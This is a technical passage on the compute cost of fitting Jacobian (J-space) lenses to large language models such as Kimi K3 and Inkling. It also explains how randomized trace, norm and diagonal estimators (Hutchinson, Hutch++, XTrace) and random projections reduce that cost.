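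Larger batches need more memory. In the running example, activations take 1.4 GB for one 128-token prompt and 87 GB for 64 copies. The copies also need their own forward pass, but this adds little compute. At B = 64, it is equivalent to 64 single-prompt forward passes, compared with 7,168 backward passes.

One sweep produces the matrices for all the layers, so the earliest layer of interest determines the compute required, and later layers add only storage. In the running example, 92 running averages at four bytes per entry take 19 GB.

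The work can also be divided among machines, by coordinate or by prompt, because each coordinate and each prompt can be processed independently. In *jspace lenses*, the Hugging Face user solarkyle divided the coordinates among separate runs to fit lenses for five open models of up to 27 billion parameters, then merged the pieces. If the prompts are divided instead, so that one machine averages n₀ prompts into J₀ and another averages n₁ into J₁, the combined lens is exactly (n₀J₀ + n₁J₁)/(n₀ + n₁). Using more machines shortens the wait but leaves the total computation about the same.

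### Deriving the arithmetic cost

Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A matrix with mn weights takes mn multiplications and about as many additions per token, so a forward pass costs about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters that act on each token. The backward pass multiplies by the same matrices transposed, which costs another 2N. Training needs a further 2N to get the derivatives of the weights themselves, but lens fitting has no use for those. For P prompts of T tokens, the cost is therefore about

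$$C \approx 2\,N\,T\,d\,P.$$

The formula leaves out the P forward passes, which are negligible next to the dP backward passes, and the compute attention uses to compare tokens, which is small for short texts.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has about 12d² weights, so N is about 12Ld² for L layers, and computing the matrix takes about 24LTd³ floating-point operations per prompt. Doubling the hidden size at the same depth multiplies the computation by eight, because each pass takes four times as many operations and there are twice as many passes. Mixture-of-experts models avoid part of this growth because each token uses only a fraction of the weights.

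We can test the formula on a fit of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a hidden size of 1,024. The model has 355 million parameters, but about 53 million of them are in the embedding tables, which the backward sweep does not reach. For a 128-token prompt, the remaining 302 million give 2 × 302 million × 128 × 1,024, or 7.9 × 10¹³ operations. The count reported for the fit was 8.2 × 10¹³, within 4% of that. A backward pass used 0.95 times as many operations as a forward pass but took 1.30 times as long, because the GPU's backward code is less efficient.

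For K3, N is the number of active parameters, which Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists as 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. One 128-token prompt then takes 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, and 1,000 prompts take 1.9 × 10²⁰, about as many as running the model over 918 million tokens of text. That is a lot of computation for a diagnostic tool but modest for a company that serves such a model to customers.

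### Measured costs

The measured times are far longer than the arithmetic alone would take, and the gap varies widely between runs. The GPT-2 medium fit ran on a single L4, a small data-center GPU, in 32-bit arithmetic with eight coordinates per pass. It took 22.4 seconds per prompt and reached 12% of the GPU's peak speed.

In *jspace-lenses*, Festyve fitted a lens to a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model overnight on an Apple M4 laptop. The largest documented fit besides K3 is *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, which covers every layer of Inkling, an open mixture-of-experts model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* lists 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active.

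The K3 figures come from Fireworks AI, the vendor that did the run. It reports a total of about 592 GPU-hours over 14 passages.

| Model | Hidden size | Coordinates per pass | Hardware | Time per prompt | Trillion operations per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 8 | one L4 | 22.4 seconds | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 2,048 | 16 | M4 laptop | 9 minutes | 1.2 |
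| Inkling | 6,144 | 64 | eight H200s | 8.8 minutes | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | not stated | eight B300s | 5.25 hours | 0.4 |

The last column is the number of operations the formula predicts (for GPT-2 medium, the reported number) divided by the measured time. The K3 entry assumes that all the passages were as long as the 39-token example. If so, each B300 did useful arithmetic at a third of the laptop's rate and at less than 0.02% of its own peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats.

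K3's size does not explain its higher GPU time. A 39-token passage on K3 takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁶ operations and a 128-token prompt on Inkling takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶, yet the K3 passage used 42 GPU-hours and the Inkling prompt used 1.2. The whole Inkling fit, with 250 prompts, took about 300 GPU-hours, half of what Fireworks AI used for 14 passages.

Loading the weights doesn't explain the measured 2.6 seconds per evaluation either. According to the model card, *Kimi K3*, the weights take four bits each, so the whole model occupies about 1.4 terabytes. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in each layer. If these were chosen evenly and independently, 39 tokens would use about half of the experts, and a pass would have to read about 0.7 terabytes. A B300 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so even if the eight GPUs read one at a time, the reading would take less than a tenth of a second.

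The most likely explanation is that every pass has a fixed overhead, which the K3 run spread over few coordinates. Four-bit weights have to be expanded before standard derivative code can use them, and each pass has to start tens of thousands of small multiplications, several for each expert it uses. In the Inkling run, the software expanded the four-bit weights inside the derivative computation, and one pass took about 5.5 seconds and returned 64 rows. If the K3 run handled one coordinate per pass, each pass took half as long as Inkling's but returned only one row. This is a guess, because Fireworks AI does not describe its batching. K3's recurrent attention layers may also have slow backward code.

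### The bill for the running example

The running example uses the measured 2.6 seconds per backward evaluation without adjustment, or 21 GPU-seconds across the eight B300s. This lets us state the compute time of all the other methods in the same unit. The table below shows the compute time for the exact algorithm. The last column shows what 128-token prompts would take if K3 ran at the arithmetic rate of the Inkling fit.

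| Prompts | Backward evaluations | Time on one machine | GPU-hours at the measured K3 rate | GPU-hours at Inkling's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71,680 | 2.2 days | 420 | 35 |
| 100 | 716,800 | 22 days | 4,200 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 7,168,000 | 219 days | 42,000 | 3,500 |

The measured rate comes from short passages, which use about half of the experts. Passages of 128 tokens would use about 90%, so full-length prompts might take somewhat longer than the table shows. The table could overestimate the time by more than that, because better batching alone could plausibly make the exact computation ten times faster. An estimator that saves a factor of ten in theory should therefore be compared with a well-batched exact sweep.

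Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who hopes to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models, counts 10 × d backward passes on 128-token prompts in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* and calls this "doable even on frontier models". The first row of the table supports this, since any company that can host such a model can run one machine for two days. But his judgement depends on ten prompts being enough. At 1,000 prompts, Anthropic's default, the computation would occupy 100 machines for more than two days at the measured K3 rate.

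### The number of prompts as the first approximation

Using fewer prompts is the simplest way to reduce the computation, which falls in proportion to the number of prompts. This approach needs no new algorithm and introduces no bias.

Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 and found that ten were enough to beat the older lenses on Sonnet 4.5. They scored each lens on prompts with known intermediate concepts, by how high it ranked the concept and how much the model's output changed when they removed the corresponding direction.

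Others have settled on numbers in between, and the largest models tend to get the fewest prompts.

- Fireworks AI used 14 passages for K3.
- *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* documents a lens for a model of about 280 billion parameters, fitted on 25 prompts.
- solarkyle used 75 to 100 for models of up to 27 billion parameters.
- Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, used 100 for two models of 3 and 7 billion.

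The Inkling fit, with its 250 prompts, is the exception, and its efficient software probably has much to do with that.

A good ranking of concepts doesn't imply an accurate matrix. If the prompts are independent draws and s is the typical distance of a per-prompt Jacobian from the true average, in the Frobenius norm, then the average of n prompts has a typical error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The GPT-2 medium fit followed this law, so going from 10 prompts to 1,000 multiplies the compute by 100 and divides the error by 10. When a few prompts have enormous Jacobians, it can take more prompts before the error follows the law. Gurnee and colleagues found that the individual matrices are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for this to matter, and they tried medians and outlier filters as alternatives to the plain mean.

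Comparing the lenses computed from two halves of the data gives an estimate of the error, even though the true average is unknown. Each half contains n/2 prompts, so its lens has an expected squared error of 2s²/n. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared distance between the half-lenses is 4s²/n, four times the expected squared error of the full lens. The error of the full lens is therefore about half the distance between the half-lenses.

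The Inkling fit includes such a pair, with 125 prompts in each half, and its page reports a median CKA of 0.997 between matching layers of the two. CKA compares the overall geometry of two sets of vectors, ignoring rotation and scale. The high score shows that the broad structure has stabilized, but it is much less informative about the error in individual entries because the strongest directions dominate it.

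Another common check is how much the running average still moves, but this movement is smaller than the error. If a prompt's Jacobian is typically a distance s from the average, the nth prompt moves the average by about s/n, while the error is s/√n, which is √n times larger. Festyve reports that the average changed by about 5% at the end of the 40-prompt DeepSeek Coder fit. If that is the effect of the last prompt, the error is about 0.05 × √40, or 32%, and s is about twice the norm of the average. A model with the same scatter would need 400 prompts for an error of 10%, and ten prompts would leave it at 63%.

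Measurements by Gu and colleagues point to a similar degree of scatter. For a given token, they computed the direction in the residual stream that most increases the token's score, and compared these directions across texts. They prove that the average cosine between any fixed direction and these directions is at most √κ, where κ is the average cosine between directions from different texts. Halfway through the network, this limit was 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B, so κ was only about 0.09 and 0.12.

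The average of n independent unit vectors with mean cosine κ has a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa\, n}}.$$

For the two models, this gives 101% and 85% at n = 10, and 10% and 8% at n = 1,000. A prompt should do better than a single vector because it averages over about a hundred positions. The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens, which these directions omit. Given these figures, a ten-prompt lens is still likely to be far from the true average in the Frobenius norm, even where its rankings are useful. Adding prompts cannot bring the average close to the Jacobian of any one text, because the √κ limit applies even to the exact average.

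Early layers need the most prompts. In the GPT-2 medium fit, the error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20 for the same number of prompts, so layer 4 needs about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy. Each prompt also takes longer at layer 4. A backward pass with eight coordinates took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 milliseconds for each layer it crossed, which comes to 24 seconds per prompt for a sweep back to layer 4 and 5 seconds for a sweep back to layer 20. Layer 4 therefore takes about 70 times as much computation as layer 20 to reach the same accuracy.

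Lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, so ending the sweep before it reaches those layers would cut the time for a K3 passage from 5.25 hours to about 3.5. The remaining layers also converge fastest.

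## Hutchinson-style estimators for traces, norms and diagonals

An exact sweep of Kimi K3 takes 5.25 hours per passage because it computes every entry of the Jacobian. Often a researcher only wants one number that summarizes those entries, such as how strongly a layer affects the output. Random probes can estimate such a number to within about a percent in a few minutes. The technique is usually called Hutchinson's estimator, after a 1989 paper, but *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) credits Girard with proposing the modern form in 1987.

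### The identity and its variance

Take a square matrix A and a random probe v whose entries have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, so that the covariance matrix $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ is the identity. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[v^\top A v] = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j] = \sum_i A_{ii} = \operatorname{tr}(A).$$

The off-diagonal terms average to zero, and each diagonal term is multiplied by one. Each probe computes the product Av, then takes its dot product with v. The estimator averages the results of k independent probes.

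For a symmetric A and probes with independent entries, Ghyselincks (2026), in *Trace Estimation for Implicit Matrices*, derives the variance of one probe's result:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v^\top A v) = 2\sum_{i \neq j} A_{ij}^2 + \big(\mathbb{E}[v_i^4] - 1\big)\sum_i A_{ii}^2.$$

A standard normal entry has a mean fourth power of 3, so Gaussian probes have variance $2\|A\|_F^2$. If the entries are random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability, the fourth power is always 1 and the diagonal of A doesn't contribute to the variance. The mean fourth power can't be below 1, so no other probe with independent entries has a lower variance. If A isn't symmetric, the formulas apply to its symmetric part, $(A + A^\top)/2$, because A and its transpose give the same $v^\top A v$.

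Consider the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has trace 6 and squared Frobenius norm 18. There are eight sign vectors of length three, but v and −v give the same results, so four rows cover every case. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

| Probe v | Jv | v · Jv | Squared length of Jv | v ⊙ Jv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 2) | 8 | 22 | (3, 3, 2) |
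| (1, 1, −1) | (3, 5, 0) | 8 | 34 | (3, 5, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | (1, −3, 0) | 4 | 10 | (1, 3, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 2) | 4 | 6 | (1, 1, 2) |
| Mean | | 6 | 18 | (2, 3, 1) |

The third column averages to the trace. Its variance is 4, which matches the formula because the −1 and the 1 cancel in the symmetric part, leaving two off-diagonal entries of 1. With Gaussian probes, the variance would be 32.

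Random signs suit transformers well. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) points out that a layer's Jacobian is the identity plus the derivative of what the layer adds to its input. The identity contributes exactly d, the hidden size, to every trace estimate made with random signs, whereas with Gaussian probes it alone would add an error of about 120 per probe at a hidden size of 7,168.

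One-hot probes, scaled to the right length, also satisfy the identity, but Epperly and colleagues advise against them unless the matrix has a structure that suits them. If a few diagonal entries account for most of the trace, a one-hot probe will usually miss them.

### Norms, overlaps and diagonals

The squared Frobenius norm of J is the trace of $J^\top J$, and $v^\top J^\top J v$ is the squared length of Jv, so one JVP with a random v gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm (fourth column of the table). The squared length of uJ, from one VJP with a random u on the output side, works equally well. Divided by d, the squared norm is the average squared factor by which J stretches a unit vector in a random direction.

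The overlap of two Jacobians is the sum of the products of their matching entries, $\operatorname{tr}(J_1^\top J_2)$. Its estimator multiplies both matrices by the same probe $v$ and takes the dot product $(J_1 v)\cdot(J_2 v)$. Dividing the overlap by the two Frobenius norms gives a cosine, which is 1 for matrices that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones. Researchers can use this cosine to compare the Jacobians for two prompts, or those of the same layer before and after fine-tuning.

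The same products can be used to estimate the diagonal. Leaving out the final sum in v · Jv gives the vector v ⊙ Jv, whose mean is the diagonal, as in the last column. Baston and Nakatsukasa (2022) show in *Stochastic diagonal estimation* that with random signs, the variance of entry i is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in row i. In the example, the variances are 1, 2 and 1.

At realistic sizes, estimating individual diagonal entries can take far more probes than estimating the trace. Suppose a 7,168 × 7,168 Jacobian has 1 everywhere on the diagonal and 0.1, with random signs, everywhere else. One hundred random-sign probes estimate its trace to within about 1%, because the errors of the individual entries mostly cancel in the sum, but the typical error of each diagonal entry is 85%. Reducing that to 10% takes 7,167 probes, one fewer than computing the whole matrix exactly.

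The lengths of the rows are easier to estimate. Squaring the entries of Jv and averaging over k Gaussian or random-sign probes estimates every squared row length with a relative error of at most $\sqrt{2/k}$. A large row doesn't affect the estimates for the others, as it would if one applied the diagonal estimator to $JJ^\top$. Multiplying Jv by the unembedding matrix before squaring gives estimates of the squared lengths of the J-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary. By Epperly and colleagues' bound, about 410 Gaussian probes keep all the estimates for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens within 50% of the true values, with 99% probability. The number of probes needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

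### Why hidden size does not enter

Write G for $J^\top J$. With Gaussian probes, one estimate of the squared norm has mean tr(G) and variance $2\|G\|_F^2$, so the relative error of an average over k probes is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2/k}\;\|G\|_F}{\operatorname{tr}(G)} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k\,r}}, \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G)^2}{\|G\|_F^2}.$$

Here r is the effective rank, which equals 1 if J stretches a single direction and d if J stretches all directions equally. Hidden size affects the error only through r, so a larger model needs more probes only if its Jacobian concentrates its weight on fewer directions.

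With 100 probes and an effective rank of 200, the relative error of the squared norm is $\sqrt{2/20{,}000}$, or 1%. Taking the square root roughly halves the relative error, so the norm is accurate to about 0.5%. With the same number of probes and an effective rank of 1, the error of the squared norm would be 14%. In the three-by-three example, tr(G) is 18 and $\|G\|_F^2$ is 210, so the effective rank r is 1.54 and a single Gaussian probe has a relative error of 114%. Random signs never give a larger error than Gaussian probes, and here they reduce it to 61%.

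The cosine between two Jacobians has a similar guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error of the overlap, divided by the product of the two norms, is at most $\sqrt{2/(k\sqrt{r_1 r_2})}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two effective ranks. With 100 probes and effective ranks of 200, this bound is 0.01, which is about 1% of a cosine near 1 but 10% of a cosine of 0.1.

A rough estimate needs very few probes. Epperly and colleagues calculate that one Gaussian probe estimates the Frobenius norm of any matrix to within a factor of ten with probability at least 92%. Two probes raise this to 99%, and three to 99.9%.

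In practice the effective rank is unknown beforehand, but the scatter among the k results gives an error estimate without any further Jacobian products. The products already computed also give an estimate of the effective rank. For two independent probes u and u′, the squared dot product of uJ and u′J has mean $\|G\|_F^2$, and k probes give k(k − 1)/2 such pairs. If the weight is spread evenly over 200 directions, 100 probes give the effective rank to within a few percent.

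### The price in the running example

Fireworks AI measured 2.6 seconds per backward evaluation on K3. At that rate, 100 probes take 4.3 minutes on one machine, or 0.58 GPU-hours. The exact sweep requires 7,168 evaluations. Both methods cover all 92 earlier layers.

Batching helps random probes as much as it helps exact rows. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* used batches of 64 and needed 96 passes per prompt for its exact fit. At the same batch size, 100 random vectors would take two passes per prompt.

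*Q-WAM* (2026), a method for storing robot-control models in four-bit numbers, backpropagates Gaussian probes from the model's actions to estimate which activations most affect those actions.

The order of averaging and squaring determines which norm the probes estimate. If the backward pass starts with the same u at every target position, and uJ is averaged over source positions before squaring, the probes estimate the squared norm of the per-prompt Jacobian. This norm can be small even if the Jacobians between individual positions are large, because they may cancel. Drawing a separate u for each target position, and summing the squared lengths of the resulting vectors over source positions, estimates the total squared norm of all the position-to-position Jacobians.

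Whether each prompt can have its own probe also depends on the quantity being estimated. An estimate of the average squared norm of the per-prompt Jacobians can use a new probe for each prompt, so 100 backward passes could cover 100 prompts. Estimating the norm of the average Jacobian requires the same probes on every prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 100 probes, that takes 100,000 passes, or three days on one machine, compared with 219 days to compute the exact matrix.

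There is a further trap in the norm of the average. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates the Frobenius norm of an averaged $J^\top J$ with 65,536 rows, using 96 random-sign probes and 96 examples, and averages the products over examples before squaring. It shows that the result is still too large on average, because scatter between examples adds to the squared norm. The same happens with the lens matrix. If a per-prompt Jacobian typically lies a distance s from the true average, an average over n prompts has an expected squared norm of

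$$\|\bar J\|_F^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

For the DeepSeek Coder lens, s seemed to be about twice the norm of the average. With ten prompts, the squared norm would then be 40% too large, and adding probes would not correct it.

Using the overlap between two different prompts' Jacobians avoids this bias, because their scatter is independent and the expected overlap is exactly $\|\bar J\|_F^2$. Subtracting the average overlap from the average squared norm leaves s², which determines how many prompts a lens needs. A trial with 20 prompts and 100 shared probes would give a rough value of s before a full fit. It would take 2,000 backward passes on K3, or about an hour and a half.

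### Hutch++ and XTrace

Hutchinson's estimator is least accurate when a few directions dominate. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, measure those directions exactly and use random probes only for the rest. The steps for a matrix A are:

1. Multiply A by t random vectors. The results lean toward the directions that A stretches most.
2. Compute a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span these results, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
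3. Multiply A by Q, which takes another t products, and compute $\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top A Q)$. This is the exact trace of the part of A inside the span.
4. Draw s new probes, remove their components along Q, and apply Hutchinson's estimator to what remains.
5. Add the results of steps 3 and 4.

Steps 1 and 2, known as range finding, also underlie low-rank approximation. The original version uses a third of the products for each of steps 1, 3 and 4.

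Suppose, for example, that $J^\top J$ has 1,010 eigenvalues, ten equal to 100 and a thousand equal to 1. Its trace is 2,000 and its effective rank is about 40. Epperly and colleagues prove that with t = 2q + 1, the mean squared error is at most 4/s times the sum of the squared eigenvalues after the q largest. With q = 10, t = 21 and s = 58, Hutch++ uses 100 products and has a root-mean-square relative error of at most 0.42%. Each product with $J^\top J$ takes one JVP and one VJP, so the total is 200 passes. Plain Gaussian probes, which take one pass each, would need about 2,900 passes for the same error.

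Step 4 wastes some information, because its probes contribute nothing to Q. Epperly, Tropp and Webber (2023), in *XTrace*, let every probe serve both purposes:

1. Draw m/2 random vectors and multiply A by each.
2. Leave out one vector and compute Q from the products of the others.
3. Compute the exact trace inside the span of Q, and use the vector left out to estimate the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, leaving out each vector in turn, and average the m/2 results.

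Each Q differs in only one direction from the Q built from all m/2 vectors, so m/2 further products with this full Q are enough for every choice of Q, bringing the total to m. The spread of the m/2 results also gives an error estimate.

A variant called XNysTrace works only for positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices $A$ with $v^\top A v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. XNysTrace builds its approximation from a single round of products, so all $m$ vectors can help capture the directions that $A$ stretches most.

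The XTrace paper compares the methods on a quantum-physics matrix with 262,144 rows, whose eigenvalues drop by a factor of 4,600 after the 19th. With 40 products, XTrace was 240 times as accurate as Hutch++, and XNysTrace was 2,400 times as accurate. Hutch++ uses only a third of its products to find directions, so it needs about 60 to cover the 19 eigenvalues before the drop, while XTrace needs about 40 and XNysTrace about 20. The drop makes this an unusually favorable case. On a similar matrix with slowly falling eigenvalues, the 2026 survey found little difference among the methods, including Hutchinson's.

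### What the guarantees cover

For a positive semidefinite matrix, Hutch++ reaches a relative error of ε with at most 5/ε + 7 matrix-vector products, whatever the eigenvalues. Hutchinson's estimator can need up to 2/ε². For an error of 1%, the bounds are 507 products for Hutch++ and 20,000 for Hutchinson's estimator. Meyer and colleagues also prove that no method based on matrix-vector products can improve on the 1/ε scaling by more than a logarithmic factor for every positive semidefinite matrix. XTrace has the same 1/ε scaling.

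These guarantees apply to $J^\top J$, because $v^\top J^\top J v$ is a squared length and can't be negative. They don't apply to J. The trace of a general Jacobian can be close to zero while its entries are large, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns every vector by 90 degrees. Its trace is 0 and both its singular values are 1, so no error of a fixed size is small relative to the trace. For general square matrices, Meyer and colleagues bound the error by ε times the sum of the singular values. In a positive semidefinite matrix, that sum equals the trace. In a Jacobian it may be many times larger.

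The guarantees are also less attractive once one counts passes. For a relative error of 1%, Hutch++ needs 1,014 passes, half in forward mode and half in reverse mode, while plain VJP probes need 20,000 divided by the effective rank. The Hutch++ guarantee is better only for effective ranks below about 20. For an error of 0.1%, it requires 10,014 passes, more than the 7,168 needed to compute the exact Jacobian at hidden size 7,168. Hutch++ can do much better than its guarantee when the eigenvalues fall fast, but a researcher doesn't know in advance whether they will.

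K3's recurrent attention layers also have no ready-made fast code for the JVP half of each product, and the double-backward substitute that Rohweder and colleagues used rules out fused attention kernels. The dominant directions differ from layer to layer, so Hutch++ has to run separately for each. With 100 products per layer, all 92 layers would take the equivalent of about 9,200 full-depth passes. An exact sweep takes less compute than that, and 100 backward probes take 1/92 as much. The simplest estimator is therefore the best choice for a profile over all layers, unless the effective rank turns out to be very low.

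### The neural tangent kernel study

The neural tangent kernel describes how one training step changes a network's outputs. If the outputs on a set of inputs are stacked into a vector of length n, and J is the Jacobian of that vector with respect to the parameters, then the kernel is the n × n matrix $JJ^\top$. Its (i, j) entry measures how much a small training step that pushes output j also moves output i. The kernel is positive semidefinite, and multiplying it by a vector takes one VJP followed by one JVP.

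Hazelden (2025), in *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation*, tested Hutch++ on neural tangent kernels against one-sided estimators, which need only one mode of differentiation. These take the squared length of uJ for random u in output space, or of Jv for random v in parameter space. Hazelden makes half of the probes perpendicular to one another and sums their exact contributions to the trace. The other half estimate the contribution from outside the first half's span. That span is random, whereas Hutch++ chooses one that follows the directions in which the kernel is largest.

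Two tests of trace estimation ran each estimator 50 times on a desktop CPU. One used a feed-forward network with 15 layers of 64 units and 50 random inputs. The other used a GRU, a recurrent network, with 64 units, 15 time steps and 50 inputs. Its outputs were the hidden activations at every step.

| | Feed-forward network | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, n | 3,200 | 48,000 |
| Parameters | 64,704 | 14,592 |
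| Time for the exact trace | 1.96 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Speed-up at 1% error | about 80 times | over 10,000 times |
| Best one-sided estimator | reverse mode | forward mode |
| Hutch++ at high accuracy | error below 10⁻⁶ in 0.06 seconds | error of 10⁻⁴ in about 10 seconds |

The one-sided estimators were more efficient when a rough answer was enough. On the feed-forward network, reverse mode alone gave the most accurate estimate for its running time when fewer than 100 samples were used. On the GRU, forward mode alone was fastest until the required error fell to between 0.1% and 0.2%. Beyond those points Hutch++ was faster, because its error is inversely proportional to the number of products, while the one-sided error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number.

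In both tests, the mode that draws its probes from the smaller space did better, and Hazelden recommends choosing the mode by this rule. The number of dimensions can't fully explain the difference, because $JJ^\top$ and $J^\top J$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so plain Gaussian probes have the same variance on either side. But perpendicular probes cover a larger share of a smaller space, and the two modes run at different speeds. For a Jacobian between two residual streams, both spaces have d dimensions, so the rule doesn't favor either mode.

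A third test used a small digit classifier and 512 test images, with n = 5,120. Hazelden estimated the kernel's norm, its effective rank, and its alignment, which is the cosine between the kernels before and after training. Hutch++ with 60 samples reached 1% error on all three in about 1% of the exact calculation's time. Reaching 0.01% error took 7.5% of the exact time for the norm and alignment, and about 25% for the effective rank.

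The savings are large, but the networks are tiny and their kernels are effectively low-rank, which is the best case for Hutch++. The result that applies most directly to language models is that one-sided probes are hard to beat at an accuracy of about 1%.

### Earlier uses in training

Researchers used these estimators in training before they used them to study trained networks. Jacobian-norm regularization adds the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm to the training loss so that small changes in the input have less effect on the output. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) applies this regularization to the layers of language models, with a few Gaussian probes per estimate. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives versions with input probes and with output probes. The input version can restrict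 the probes to directions perpendicular to the input, so that it penalizes only the network's response to those directions.

Continuous normalizing flows are generative models that turn random noise into data by moving each point along a learned velocity field. As a point moves, the log of the probability density at its location changes at a rate equal to minus the trace of the field's Jacobian, J. Computing the trace exactly takes one product per dimension at every step of the path, so flows often use Hutchinson's estimator with a single probe. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) proposes using Hutch++ instead. It quotes error bounds proportional to the trace, which hold for positive semidefinite matrices but not for the Jacobian of every velocity field.

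As with forward gradients, training averages out the noise over many steps, so one probe per step can be enough. A researcher who compares two layers on a few prompts doesn't get this averaging, so they need the error estimate.

### Which questions a single number answers

The clearest use is measuring sensitivity by layer. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of how language models work through chains of reasoning, measures how much each part of a transformer block expands a small perturbation on average, which is a rescaled Frobenius norm. It also computes the largest possible expansion, the top singular value. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computes 1,000 exact Jacobians for each of 32 layers, in models with hidden sizes up to 4,096. At that largest size, 100 probes per Jacobian would estimate the Frobenius norm with about a fortieth of the matrix-vector products. The probes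 wouldn't give the eigenvalues or the condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest).

Other questions of this kind are whether fine-tuning changed a layer's Jacobian, whether the model uses a layer in similar ways on two prompts, and whether the effective rank is low enough to make a compressed copy worth trying.

Very different matrices can have the same Frobenius norm. At hidden size 7,168, for example, the identity matrix has the same norm as a matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 84.7 and maps all orthogonal directions to zero. Their effective ranks are 7,168 and 1, but the effective rank doesn't identify the direction that the second matrix stretches.

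These numbers also don't determine which words a lens would decode from an activation. Rotating every output of J leaves its norm, effective rank and singular values unchanged, but the same activation would then decode into different words. Measuring the overlap between the original and rotated matrices would detect the change, but not which words it affected.

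## Random projections for rebuilding or compressing the whole matrix

One backward pass from a random vector $c$ gives the $d$-dimensional vector $c^\top J$, where $d$ is the hidden size. Its squared length estimates the squared norm of $J$. Multiplying it by $c$ again gives a very rough estimate of $J$, and the average of many such estimates approaches the whole matrix. At least one set of public Jacobian lenses appears to use this method. However, its error grows with the square root of $d$, and an exact sweep over fewer prompts has a lower expected error for the same number of backward passes. Random projections are much better at compressing derivatives that a backward pass has already produced.

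### The outer-product estimator

For one prompt, the steps are:

1. Draw a probe c whose d entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Start a backward pass from c at the output. It returns the row vector $c^\top J$.
3. Form the outer product of c and $c^\top J$. This is a d × d matrix whose row i is $c^\top J$ multiplied by the ith entry of c.
4. Repeat with k probes and average the results.

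In symbols,

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i c_i^\top J.$$

The estimator is unbiased because $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$ is the identity matrix, which makes the mean of $cc^\top J$ equal to $J$. The trace of $\hat J$ is Hutchinson's estimate of the trace of $J$.

The two-by-two Jacobian with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) shows how rough one probe is. The probe (1, 1) returns (2, 11), and the probe (1, −1) returns (10, 5). Their outer products are

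$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 11 \\ 2 & 11 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ -10 & -5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two estimates average to J, but each has a squared error of 125, which is the squared norm of J.

The forward-mode counterpart of this estimator is $(Jv)v^\top$. Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues use rank-one estimates from forward-mode products in GrAPE, a training method that replaces the backward pass with separate feedback matrices for each layer.

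### Deriving the error for one Jacobian

Since the estimator is unbiased, its expected squared error is its expected squared norm minus $\|J\|_F^2$. The estimator is an outer product, so its squared norm is the product of the two vectors' squared lengths, $\|c\|^2\,\|c^\top J\|^2$.

With random signs, $\|c\|^2$ is always d, and $\|c^\top J\|^2$ has mean $\|J\|_F^2$. One probe therefore has an expected squared error of $(d-1)\|J\|_F^2$, and averaging k independent probes divides this by k.

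With Gaussian probes, each column of the estimate is c times the dot product of c with the matching column of J. This is a forward gradient with that column in place of g, so the forward-gradient error law applies to every column. Summing over columns gives an expected squared error of $(d+1)\|J\|_F^2$ for one probe.

The third choice is k perpendicular probes of length √d in random directions. The estimator is (d/k)PJ, where P projects onto the span of the probes. A random projection keeps a fraction k/d of the squared norm on average. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) gives this identity for a sketch used in training image generators. The expected squared norm of the estimate is therefore $(d/k)\|J\|_F^2$.

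The table below gives the resulting laws and the typical (root-mean-square) relative error at a hidden size of 4,096.

| Probes | Squared relative error | k = 32 | k = 2,048 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | (d + 1)/k | 1,130% | 141% | 100% |
| Random signs | (d − 1)/k | 1,130% | 141% | 100% |
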